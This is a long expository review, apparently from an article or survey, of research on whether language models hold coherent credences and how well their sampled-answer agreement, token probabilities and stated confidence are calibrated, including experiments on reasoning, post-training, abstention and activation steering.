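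They don't think norms about updating on evidence apply to current models, because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports an experiment that treats passages in the prompt as evidence. Models had high confidence when the passage was relevant and low confidence when it was irrelevant. Only the first result is what we'd expect of a credence, since irrelevant evidence should not change a credence.

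### A claim at 0.7 and its negation at 0.5

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that a bridge will open on time and, in a separate chat, 0.5 that it won't. The two should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. Someone who treated these numbers as fair prices would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bridge opens on time, and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the buyer loses 20 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

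Hofweber and colleagues prefer an argument from accuracy, which they take from the philosopher James Joyce. It uses the Brier score (lower is better), here as a total instead of an average:

| Credences in the claim and its negation | Total if the claim is true | Total if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The coherent pair is closer to the truth in both cases. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth in every case. Incoherence is therefore a fault for anyone who aims at the truth, even if nobody offers bets.

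The test can show that there is a problem, but not its cause. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, suggest that the model's beliefs may violate the axioms or that the method may not measure those beliefs accurately. A third possibility is that the model has no belief to measure.

It also matters who is supposed to hold the belief. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out that separate calls to a model have separate contexts, so the axioms alone don't require the two reports to agree. Matta and colleagues treat separate calls as separate estimates of the same set of credences. If each chat counts as a different believer, the 0.7 and the 0.5 are a disagreement, as between two people, and they are incoherent only if a single believer, the trained model, gave both.

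In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran this kind of test on Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, with its written reasoning switched off. For each of 160 short texts, they asked the model whether each of three possible labels applied, and whether it did not. They measured the model's probability of "yes" relative to "no", which is close to Hofweber and colleagues' definition of credence, and also had the model state probabilities. The sum of the probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by an average of 0.293 for the token probabilities and 0.122 for the stated ones.

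The two methods also erred in opposite directions. By token probability, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, while the stated probabilities added up to slightly more than 1 on average. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the measurement method. They also warn that passing the test proves little, because a model could pass by giving every label a probability of 1/3 and every negation 2/3.

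The strongest current models do much better than the early studies suggested. In April 2025, Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, found that the models of the time could not give coherent probabilities. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer models, which mostly passed simple checks such as whether a claim and its negation add up to 1. He also set them a harder task. Suppose a model puts the chance that a news source is careful at 0.6, and the chance that its story is true at 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. The overall chance that the story is true should then be

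0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate chat. The direct answers differed from the calculated ones by an average of 1.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Three of the other five models had sizeable gaps that persisted when he reworded the questions, so unstable answers can't fully explain those gaps.

These results are evidence against the idea that models must be incoherent. They are weaker evidence that models have credences, because Potash's prompts contained all the relevant information, and often the exact probabilities. A model that calculates correctly will answer such questions coherently whether or not it has credences of its own.

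### An experiment from 2024

Pawitan and Holmes reached the bluntest sceptical conclusion in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (December 2024). They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2 on 187 questions about causes, 250 about whether arguments were valid, and 46 statistical puzzles. They measured confidence in several ways, including a score from 0 to 100, betting odds, and whether the model kept its answer when asked to think again. They set the temperature to 0, which left very little randomness.

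GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo gave themselves a score of 100 on every argument, although no model got more than 70% right at the first attempt. When they asked GPT-4-turbo to think again about the arguments, it changed 98% of its wrong answers but also 83% of its right ones. On the questions about causes, the wording of the request made a large difference:

| Model | Kept its answer after "Please think again carefully" | Kept it after giving a score and hearing that double-checking was routine |
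|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 98% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 39% | 65% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 13% | 98% |

On the same questions, GPT-4o gave even odds on 55% of its answers. Pawitan and Holmes suspect that it misunderstood the request.

Pawitan and Holmes concluded that the models of the time "do not have any internally coherent sense of confidence". The data don't quite establish this. As they point out, a request to think again can suggest that the answer was wrong, so a model that changes its answer may be deferring to the user rather than showing doubt. The models were also right more often when they kept their answers than when they changed them, so keeping an answer was some evidence that it was right. The experiment does show that these ways of asking didn't measure a single quantity in those three models. Pawitan and Holmes warned that later models might not have the same weaknesses.

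### Replies to the doubt

One reply is that people are incoherent too. Li and colleagues cite psychological research showing that when people separately judge the probabilities of three or more possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, their answers typically add up to more than 1. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for words. The numbers that people assign to opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely" don't add up to 100 on average, and those from 19 language models came closer to 100. If having credences strictly required coherence, people wouldn't have them either. This comparison removes an objection to saying that models have credences, but it gives no reason to think they do, whereas we have plenty of other reasons to think that people have beliefs.

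Another reply is that a number can be useful without being anyone's belief. Hofweber and colleagues give the example of animal tracks in snow, which inform us about the local wildlife although snow has no beliefs. Similarly, Potash found that incoherence can serve as a warning. In each model, answers with large gaps were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the correct probability as answers with small ones, measured in log-odds. Some such link is inevitable, because when two routes to the same probability disagree, at least one must be wrong. The question of belief may not matter to someone who only wants to know which answers to check.

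The most ambitious reply comes from interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder (2026) based an experiment on this view in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they gave the model 16 separate requests. In three, they asked how probable something was. In the rest, they asked for decisions, such as whether to accept a bet that gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. Someone who wants the most points on average should accept whenever the probability is above 1/3.

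Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number per case, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 responses. They inferred it from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order. A single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from many responses. Predictions for weaker models were much worse, and these models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently.

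This is the best evidence so far that something like a credence guides a model's choices. A mentalist could still object, for example, that all 16 responses concern the same patient, so the patient's symptoms could push them in the same direction without the model having any one internal state that represents its confidence. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

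Even for an interpretationist, the belief may belong to the model in a particular conversation rather than to the model in general. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five different chains of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from which chain the model had written. If these numbers express credences, then a model can have different credences in different conversations, on the same question and with the same evidence.

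## Whether the distribution over meanings matches accuracy

Whether a concept probability expresses a belief or not, researchers can test its calibration against an answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple found that these probabilities are roughly calibrated in base models that answer directly, although nobody trained the models to be calibrated, and proposed an explanation. Calibration is much less reliable in the post-trained models that most people use.

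### A gap that training should remove

Suppose a base model's leading answer has a concept probability of 0.7 on a set of questions but is right only 60% of the time. The model would do better to lower the leading meaning's total probability to 0.6, by multiplying the probability of every string with that meaning by 0.6/0.7 (about 0.86) and that of every other string by 0.4/0.3 (about 1.33).

Pre-training penalises the network by −ln p for the text that actually follows, which is here the correct answer. The adjustment doesn't change how the model divides an answer's probability among its wordings, so the only part of the average penalty that changes is the part due to the split between the leading meaning and everything else:

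before: −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

after: −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

The adjustment saves about 0.023 per question. Training that reduces the penalty wherever it easily can should therefore close the gap.

Nakkiran and colleagues state this for every model, every set of questions and every collapsing function B, the rule that sorts strings into answers. Their adjustment multiplies the probability of every string in the leading class by exp(τ), then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. The number τ lies between −1 and 1 and may depend on the concept probability of the leading class; in the example, it is −0.44. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on its leading answers exactly when no such adjustment would lower its average penalty. A more general version of the theorem covers models that are only nearly calibrated.

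### Predicting the answer before writing it

The theorem doesn't show that pre-training finds these adjustments, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pre-training makes every improvement that is easy to learn. The assumption is plausible because it doesn't require the network to be the best possible predictor, but they have proved only a weaker, related claim.

It also isn't obvious that the adjustment is easy to learn, because a model can change the probability of an answer only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. Take the Australia example, and suppose that answers with a concept probability of 0.60 are right only half the time. The model then has to cut the odds of Canberra by a third, from 3:2 to 1:1. It should open with "Canberra" less often and with "Sydney" more often, but "It's" can lead to either city. The correct method is to multiply the probability of each possible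 next token by

1 − g + g × exp(τ)

and rescale. Here g is the probability that the answer will name Canberra if the model writes that token next, and exp(τ) is 2/3. For "It's", g is 0.77, so the factor is 0.74:

| First word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| "Sydney" | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| "It's" | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| "The" | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make this correction if the values of g are available at every step. A model that can predict where its answer is heading can therefore represent the adjustment easily. It is still a conjecture that the model will learn the adjustment in training.

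The hardest prediction is probably the one before the first token, when the model has only the question. So according to the theory, a base model should be calibrated when it can predict in advance how its answers will be distributed over meanings, even if it can't predict which answer is correct. Kossen and colleagues' probes could detect high semantic entropy before the model had written anything, which suggests that many models meet this condition on short factual questions.

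The questions must also resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues had found good calibration on that dataset, but their models chose from lettered options.

### More than 650 tests

Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The factual questions came from TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and the maths problems came from GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level). Each prompt included five solved examples that showed the model whether to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for maths only, a chain of thought.

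They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, for up to 10,000 questions per dataset. Text matching was enough to group most of the maths answers, and another language model grouped the rest. In all, they ran more than 650 evaluations:

| | Direct answers | Chain of thought (maths) |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained models | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

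Among base models that answered directly, calibration had no clear relation to accuracy, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Weaker models got more questions wrong, but their leading answers also had lower concept probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, had found that calibration on lettered options improved with size. Asking for a sentence instead of a word made little difference, as one would expect if training calibrates meanings rather than particular strings. Estimating from fifty samples slightly inflates the leading answer's share, but this makes models look overconfident, so it is unlikely to explain the good calibration.

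The researchers also tested whether calibration depends on the model's ability to predict its own answers. They used GSM8K and five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and style of reply, they trained a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, to predict the final answers in the model's 50 samples directly from the question. The training requires no answer key because the adapter learns to match the model's answers, right or wrong.

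The model was well calibrated where the adapter succeeded. Prediction and calibration were both poor with chain of thought, and also when the smallest model replied in full sentences. This last case is the most informative because chain of thought can't explain it. It is also an exception to the general finding that small base models are well calibrated.

### What post-training changes

The theory depends on the −ln p penalty, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after developers train a model with rewards. To see which stage of post-training harms calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The first was the base model. The second, from a project called Zephyr, had also trained on example replies with the same −ln p penalty. The third had then gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies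 to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This suggests that training on example replies does little harm to calibration, at least in this model family. DPO introduced both a new penalty and new data, so the comparison can't show which caused the miscalibration.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) raises the possibility that the chat format, in which the model plays an assistant replying to a user, may also cause some of the miscalibration. Earlier researchers had tested post-trained models only in this format.

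Developers could also reward calibration directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes sampling several replies to each question during training and combining a reward for correct answers with a reward for making the agreement among samples track correctness. This method doesn't require the model to state its confidence.

### Why reasoning can make a model underconfident

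Suppose a base model reasons through the same word problem 50 times. It reaches the right answer 22 times, and the other 28 replies are spread over a dozen wrong numbers. The most common answer is right, but its share of the replies, taken as the model's confidence, is only 0.44. If the same thing happens on almost every problem, the most common answers will nearly always be right although their average confidence is 0.44. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K. The 0.44 understates the chance that the most common answer is right, though it accurately estimates the chance that a single reply will be right.

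Their explanation is that a model usually can't predict the result of a difficult calculation before doing it, so it can't learn how to adjust its first tokens. The extra computation that makes chain of thought useful therefore also removes the ability to predict the result, which calibration requires. The same base models were calibrated on maths when they had to answer immediately, so the subject matter isn't the cause. But switching the reasoning off would usually do more harm than good for someone who wants correct answers to maths problems.

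### Why the final token looks certain

With chain of thought, the probability of an answer a to a question x is an average over all the chains of reasoning r that the model might write:

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

Suppose 60% of a model's chains of thought conclude that Australia's capital is Canberra and 40% that it is Sydney, and the model then writes the city it settled on with a probability of 0.99. The concept probability of Canberra is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. But in any single run, the token probability of the city the model settled on is 0.99, because it depends only on the chain written in that run.

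Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this "implicit answer conditioning". They studied models that answer questions about images. In one example, the correct answer was 2 inches, but the probability of the wrong answer, 3 inches, rose as the reasoning converged on it and ended higher than it had been without reasoning.

Across models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, chain of thought generally improved accuracy but made the answer's token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The effect was stronger in a version of one model trained to reason. Confidence was lower on average after longer chains, so length alone can't explain the increase in confidence. The share of ten samples that agreed remained a reliable score and often became more reliable.

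Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, goes further and reports that in Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, a high token probability for the answer predicts an error. The evidence is that token probability gets a negative weight in a formula that combines six scores. That can happen merely because a score correlates with the others, so the weight doesn't show that high token probability would predict errors on its own.

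### A benchmark of scientific questions

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested up to 20 open-weight models on science and maths questions. They first measured the probability each model gave to the letter of its answer on multiple-choice questions. After instruction tuning, many models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it was right.

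They call this *polarisation* and distinguish it from overconfidence, since scores that are merely too high may still rank answers well. Polarised scores are nearly constant, so they are little help in choosing which answers to check, even if their calibration error is low. Müller and colleagues argue that changing the temperature can't repair polarised scores, but they didn't test this, and Kadavath and colleagues had largely repaired one assistant model that way.

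Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral were polarised. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread their probability more widely and were often calibrated as well as base models, or better. Müller and colleagues observed that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options in their reasoning, while the other two settled on one early. A final token probability near 1 is therefore common after reasoning but not inevitable. The Magistral result calls for some caution because the model often did not finish its reasoning, so the researchers cut it off and added an instruction to give a letter.

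A second experiment compared four confidence scores on 685,000 longer responses from 12 post-trained models. The average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Mostly a few high values, with little relation to accuracy |
| P(True) | Mostly extreme values, with little relation to accuracy |
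| Product of adjusted token probabilities | Close to 0 for long answers, right or wrong |
| Agreement among ten samples | Well calibrated |

Stated confidence did slightly better in reasoning models, especially gpt-oss on the hardest questions.

The good result for agreement is surprising, since Nakkiran and colleagues had found poor calibration in models of this kind. Part of the explanation may be that the multiple-choice test was easier. Müller and colleagues had the models judge each of the four options separately, so only two verdicts were possible, and "incorrect" was the right one for three of the four options. One of their summary measures, the correlation between confidence and accuracy, is also lenient, since it would be perfect even if accuracy rose only from 50% to 60% as confidence rose from 10% to 100%. But they also report good calibration on arithmetic questions with open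 answers, so the multiple-choice format can't explain the whole difference.

### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about agreement. The data are 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer-science course collected, mostly from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1. On GPQA, the results of two paired comparisons were:

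| Model and prompt | Average agreement | Leading answer right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 0.82 | 52% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 0.80 | 52% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 |

The larger model's samples agreed more often, but its answers were no more accurate. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its samples agreed, and the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Chain of thought improved the smaller model's calibration, apparently because more of its answers were right, since average agreement hardly changed. The smaller model was already badly calibrated when it answered directly, so this result is consistent with the finding that chain of thought can break calibration.

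The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the model versions they used, so Ding repeated the comparison between the two models with recorded versions and a fixed prompt, drawing 20 samples on each of 48 questions. The larger model again had a calibration error of 0.41, against 0.34 for the smaller one, and both were right 48% of the time. This repeat is too small to establish the difference in calibration error, but it makes it less likely that the missing version records explain the pattern. Some of the agreement in the original data also came from a preference for options in certain positions.

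To isolate the effect of reasoning, Althoubi used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their weights. On five benchmarks, with eight samples per question, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. For the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA, the probability of a match rose from 0.65 to 0.77. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% averaged over both models and all the benchmarks.

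Agreement still ranked answers well. With reasoning on, the smaller model's AUROC was 0.92 on one set of maths problems and 0.81 on the other four benchmarks, compared with 0.95 and 0.87 with reasoning off. Althoubi sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded unlikely tokens, so the shares don't strictly estimate concept probabilities.

### Asking a chatbot several times

Most chatbot users use post-trained models that reason before answering. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after either post-training or reasoning. If a company publishes the token probability of the final answer, a value near 1 may mean only that the reasoning reached a conclusion. A user can learn more by asking the same question in several new chats and comparing the answers. Disagreement is a good reason to check, but nine matching answers out of ten don't establish a 90% chance of being right.

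*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tests this approach on agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps. The calibration error of their agreement across runs was 0.15 for agents based on Claude and GPT-5, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.09 for Llama. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered.

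## Whether stated confidence agrees with output probabilities

Sampling fifty answers to the same question is slow, while asking a model how sure it is adds one line to the prompt. Whether the stated confidence can replace the output probabilities depends partly on how closely the two agree. Someone deciding which answers to trust also needs to know which measure better predicts whether an answer is correct, and agreement doesn't show this. The two measures can agree perfectly and both be high for the same wrong answers, and when they disagree, each may be low for some wrong answers that the other rates highly.

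### Two ways to agree

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with output probabilities in 30 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks with fixed options, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, each model picked an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers divided this rating by ten and compared it with the probability of the chosen option's token, relative to the probabilities of all the options' tokens.

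They measured agreement by correlation, which is high when the two scores rise and fall together from question to question, and by distance, which is low when the two scores are close in value. An invented case with five questions shows how these measures can diverge:

| | Scores on five questions | Correlation with token probability | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | | |
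| Stated by model A | 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Stated by model B | 0.7, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8, 0.7 | 0 | 0.12 |

Model A's ratings rank the answers in the same order as the token probabilities but are much higher. Model B's ratings are closer to the token probabilities on average but unrelated to them.

Across Zhang and colleagues' tests, the correlation between stated confidence and output probability on individual questions averaged only 0.135. At that level, either measure accounts for less than 2% of the variance in the other.

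Averaging both scores over each combination of model, task and prompt raises their correlation to 0.48. Much of this relationship arises because post-trained models tended to score higher than base models on both measures. The correlation was 0.26 among base models and almost exactly zero among post-trained ones. The correlation across individual answers, 0.135, is more relevant to users because they decide about one answer at a time.

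Post-trained models had a slightly higher correlation on individual questions than base models (0.172 against 0.118), though the difference could be due to chance. Their two scores were further apart (0.271 against 0.241), and their ratings were worse calibrated, with an error of 0.287 against 0.191.

Much of this pattern comes from how little the scores vary. Small base models mostly rated themselves 8 or 10, and large post-trained models often gave their chosen option a token probability near 1. A score that hardly varies gives little information about how questions differ. More widely spread ratings correlated better with token probabilities but were also further from them in value.

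Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" from the model's internal confidence to the user, because many different internal states can produce the same rating. Their data don't establish that the ratings are derived from the token probabilities. The data would look much the same if the ratings came from a separate self-assessment compressed into the top of the scale.

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Models did fairly badly on a task where they had to give a humorous misspelling of an artist's or film's name, but their stated confidence had a relatively high correlation with their output probabilities. The researchers suspect that confidence on this task may depend on how familiar a spelling looks.

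### High ratings on hard questions

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found a much larger gap on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. They tested five small post-trained models. Average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the average token probability. The calibration errors were:

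| Model | Accuracy | Error of token probability | Error of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Llama's token probabilities were fairly well calibrated, but its stated confidence was far too high. The models tested have 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models behind popular chatbots.

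The accuracy figures may also be somewhat low, because the researchers graded only the first character of each reply. On another test, they marked most chain-of-thought answers wrong under the same rule because the replies began with a word such as "Let" instead of the letter of an answer choice. But the grading rule can't explain the gap between stated confidence and token probability, since neither depends on the answer key.

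The size of the problem also varied with the task. On four easier tests, including one on whether a film review is positive, stated confidence and output probabilities usually had similar calibration errors, and stated confidence sometimes had the lower error. A low calibration error doesn't require much self-knowledge, since even a constant rating can be well calibrated if it matches the model's accuracy.

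### Whether models act on their confidence

A model's confidence rating may be related to what it does next even when the rating differs from the token probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers corrected the token probabilities with a temperature fitted on other questions, then recorded the probability of the chosen option. In a separate prompt, the model rated its own answer. Finally, the researchers gave it all the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

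Stated confidence and output probabilities had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4. That is higher than the 0.135 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, perhaps because these models were larger or because they rated finished answers in a separate prompt. In all four models, each signal helped predict when the model would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for the other. Stated confidence was worse than output probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

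Letting GPT-4o abstain didn't make its answers much more accurate. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. Assuming it would otherwise have given the same answers as before, about six in ten of the answers it withheld would have been right. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, which encouraged caution, although every question had one.

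The researchers also steered Gemma 3 towards low or high confidence. They found the steering direction by comparing questions where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions where the two were close in probability. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% when steered towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two thirds of this effect to a shift of probability between the answers and the option to abstain. This is nearly true by definition, because Gemma used greedy decoding and so abstained whenever abstaining had the highest probability. The experiment is good evidence that this direction controls abstention, but it doesn't test stated confidence separately.

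### Answer first, then commit or abstain

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, used a similar design to study what stated confidence measures. A model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told what would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, knowing that a fictitious user would see it, or to reply "I don't know".

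The main tests used Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o, and Qwen3 235B with its written reasoning switched off. Each model answered questions from a four-option version of SimpleQA and from the science and maths parts of MMLU-Pro, making eight combinations of model and dataset. The models rated their confidence both in ten labelled classes and on a scale from 0 to 100.

Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for each signal. One measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, and the other how well it separates answers the model commits to from those it withholds. The ranges across models and datasets were:

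| Signal | AUROC for right answers | AUROC for committing minus AUROC for right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 |
| Stated confidence, ten classes | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 |

Token probabilities predicted which answers were right better than stated confidence did. Stated confidence was usually better at predicting whether the model would answer or abstain than whether its answer was right, even with a more neutral prompt about abstaining. That decision was somewhat related to correctness, since every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones.

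The exact AUROCs are less certain than the comparison. Kumaran and colleagues reported 0.90 for GPT-4o's token probabilities on a four-option version of SimpleQA, a value above the whole range in the later paper.

Stated confidence could still measure correctness even if its AUROC is higher for whether the model commits to an answer than for whether the answer is right. Suppose a model estimates the chance that each answer is right and withholds every answer it puts below 60%. The estimate then predicts perfectly which answers the model withholds, even if it predicts poorly which answers are right.

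### Removing what the signals share

To go further, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that a straight-line relationship with token probability could account for. If answers with a token probability of 0.6 usually get a rating of 0.85, an answer rated 0.95 has a remainder of +0.10. He then tested what this remainder could predict, and did the same in reverse for token probability. The median AUROCs for the ten-class ratings were:

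| Signal | Right answers | Committing |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after removing token probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, after removing stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

With the overlap between the two measures removed, stated confidence still predicted whether the model would commit, but it was no better than chance at predicting whether the model was right. Token probability still predicted both. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is mainly a signal of readiness to commit, with an additional component unrelated to correctness.

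The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model acts on its stated confidence even though this is a poor estimate of whether an answer is correct. Suppose two answers each have a 70% chance of being right, but the model states 90% confidence in one and 50% in the other, and withholds any answer below 60%. Its stated confidence then predicts exactly which answer it will withhold, but doesn't help predict which one is right.

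Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the part that token probabilities don't explain would be noise, and should predict neither whether the answer is correct nor what the model decides. But if the model acts on a noisy estimate, the noise will also affect its decisions. Kumaran does accept that a badly informed estimate of correctness can still count as confidence. On either explanation, a rating higher than the token probability would suggest gives the user no extra reason to believe the answer.

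### The steering test

If the ratings and the decisions depend on a common internal state, that state should exist before the model is told that it can abstain. In Gemma 4, a linear probe on the hidden state right after the answer predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar probe for correctness reached 0.66. At the end of the question, before Gemma answered, the probe for the decision reached 0.68, so most of this information appeared with the answer.

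For the steering test, Kumaran derived one direction from the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest, and a second the same way using token probability. The two directions overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the most relevant layers, so he removed the shared part from each. He then added the remainders to Gemma's hidden state at the point where it decided whether to commit.

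Moving Gemma towards low stated confidence made it abstain more often. Moving it the other way had a smaller effect, probably because it already rarely abstained. Moving it along the direction specific to token probability also changed whether it abstained.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation for a shared internal cause of stated confidence and abstention, but it comes from one model and 200 test questions. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar to separate, with a cosine similarity of about 0.80 in the layer where the decision was easiest to predict. Steering also cannot show whether the shared cause is readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness, since either would change the decision.

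### When stated confidence does better

The experiments on how Gemma rates its answers found that the line break after an answer carried information that token probabilities didn't explain. This extra information doesn't necessarily make stated confidence the better guide to correctness. Kumaran's results suggest that much of it concerns what the model will do with its answer rather than whether the answer is correct. Any part that helps to detect errors may be too small to make up for the information lost when ratings cluster near the top of the scale.

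The result is less clear for models that reason before answering. Kumaran tested four of them, including Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, on four benchmarks. In 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs, stated confidence again predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness. But in four of the seven pairs with usable token probabilities, stated confidence also predicted correctness better than token probability did. Token probability is a weaker baseline here because it is often close to 1 after a chain of thought.

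Tian and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's stated confidence was better calibrated on trivia questions than agreement among its sampled answers. This doesn't contradict Kumaran's finding, which was about ranking and used token probabilities.

Stated confidence can be useful even when it is only weakly related to correctness. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, answer each question 16 times. Choosing the most common answer gave 73.1% accuracy, and weighting each answer by its stated confidence, from 0 to 10, gave 78.3%. The unweighted answers came from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so the change of prompt may account for some of the improvement.

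### The same answers with a different winner

The token probability of an answer depends on the text before it, so researchers can reach opposite conclusions even when they use the same model, questions and measure. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) isolated this effect across 20 combinations of five post-trained models (7 to 9 billion parameters) and four question-answering datasets.

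Each model wrote a short answer and its confidence in one reply. The researchers kept the answer, the stated confidence and the verdict on its correctness fixed. They then measured the average probability per token of that same answer after a bare question and after the prompt that had produced it:

| Score | Average score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
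| Token probability, original prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | same in both cases | 0.702 | 0.433 |

Stated confidence ranked the answers much better than token probability did after the bare question, but token probability ranked them better after the original prompt. Switching from the bare question to the original prompt shifted the comparison toward token probability in all 20 combinations. It changed which measure was better in 8 of them, or in 13 counting differences too small to be statistically clear. The same shift appeared in larger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

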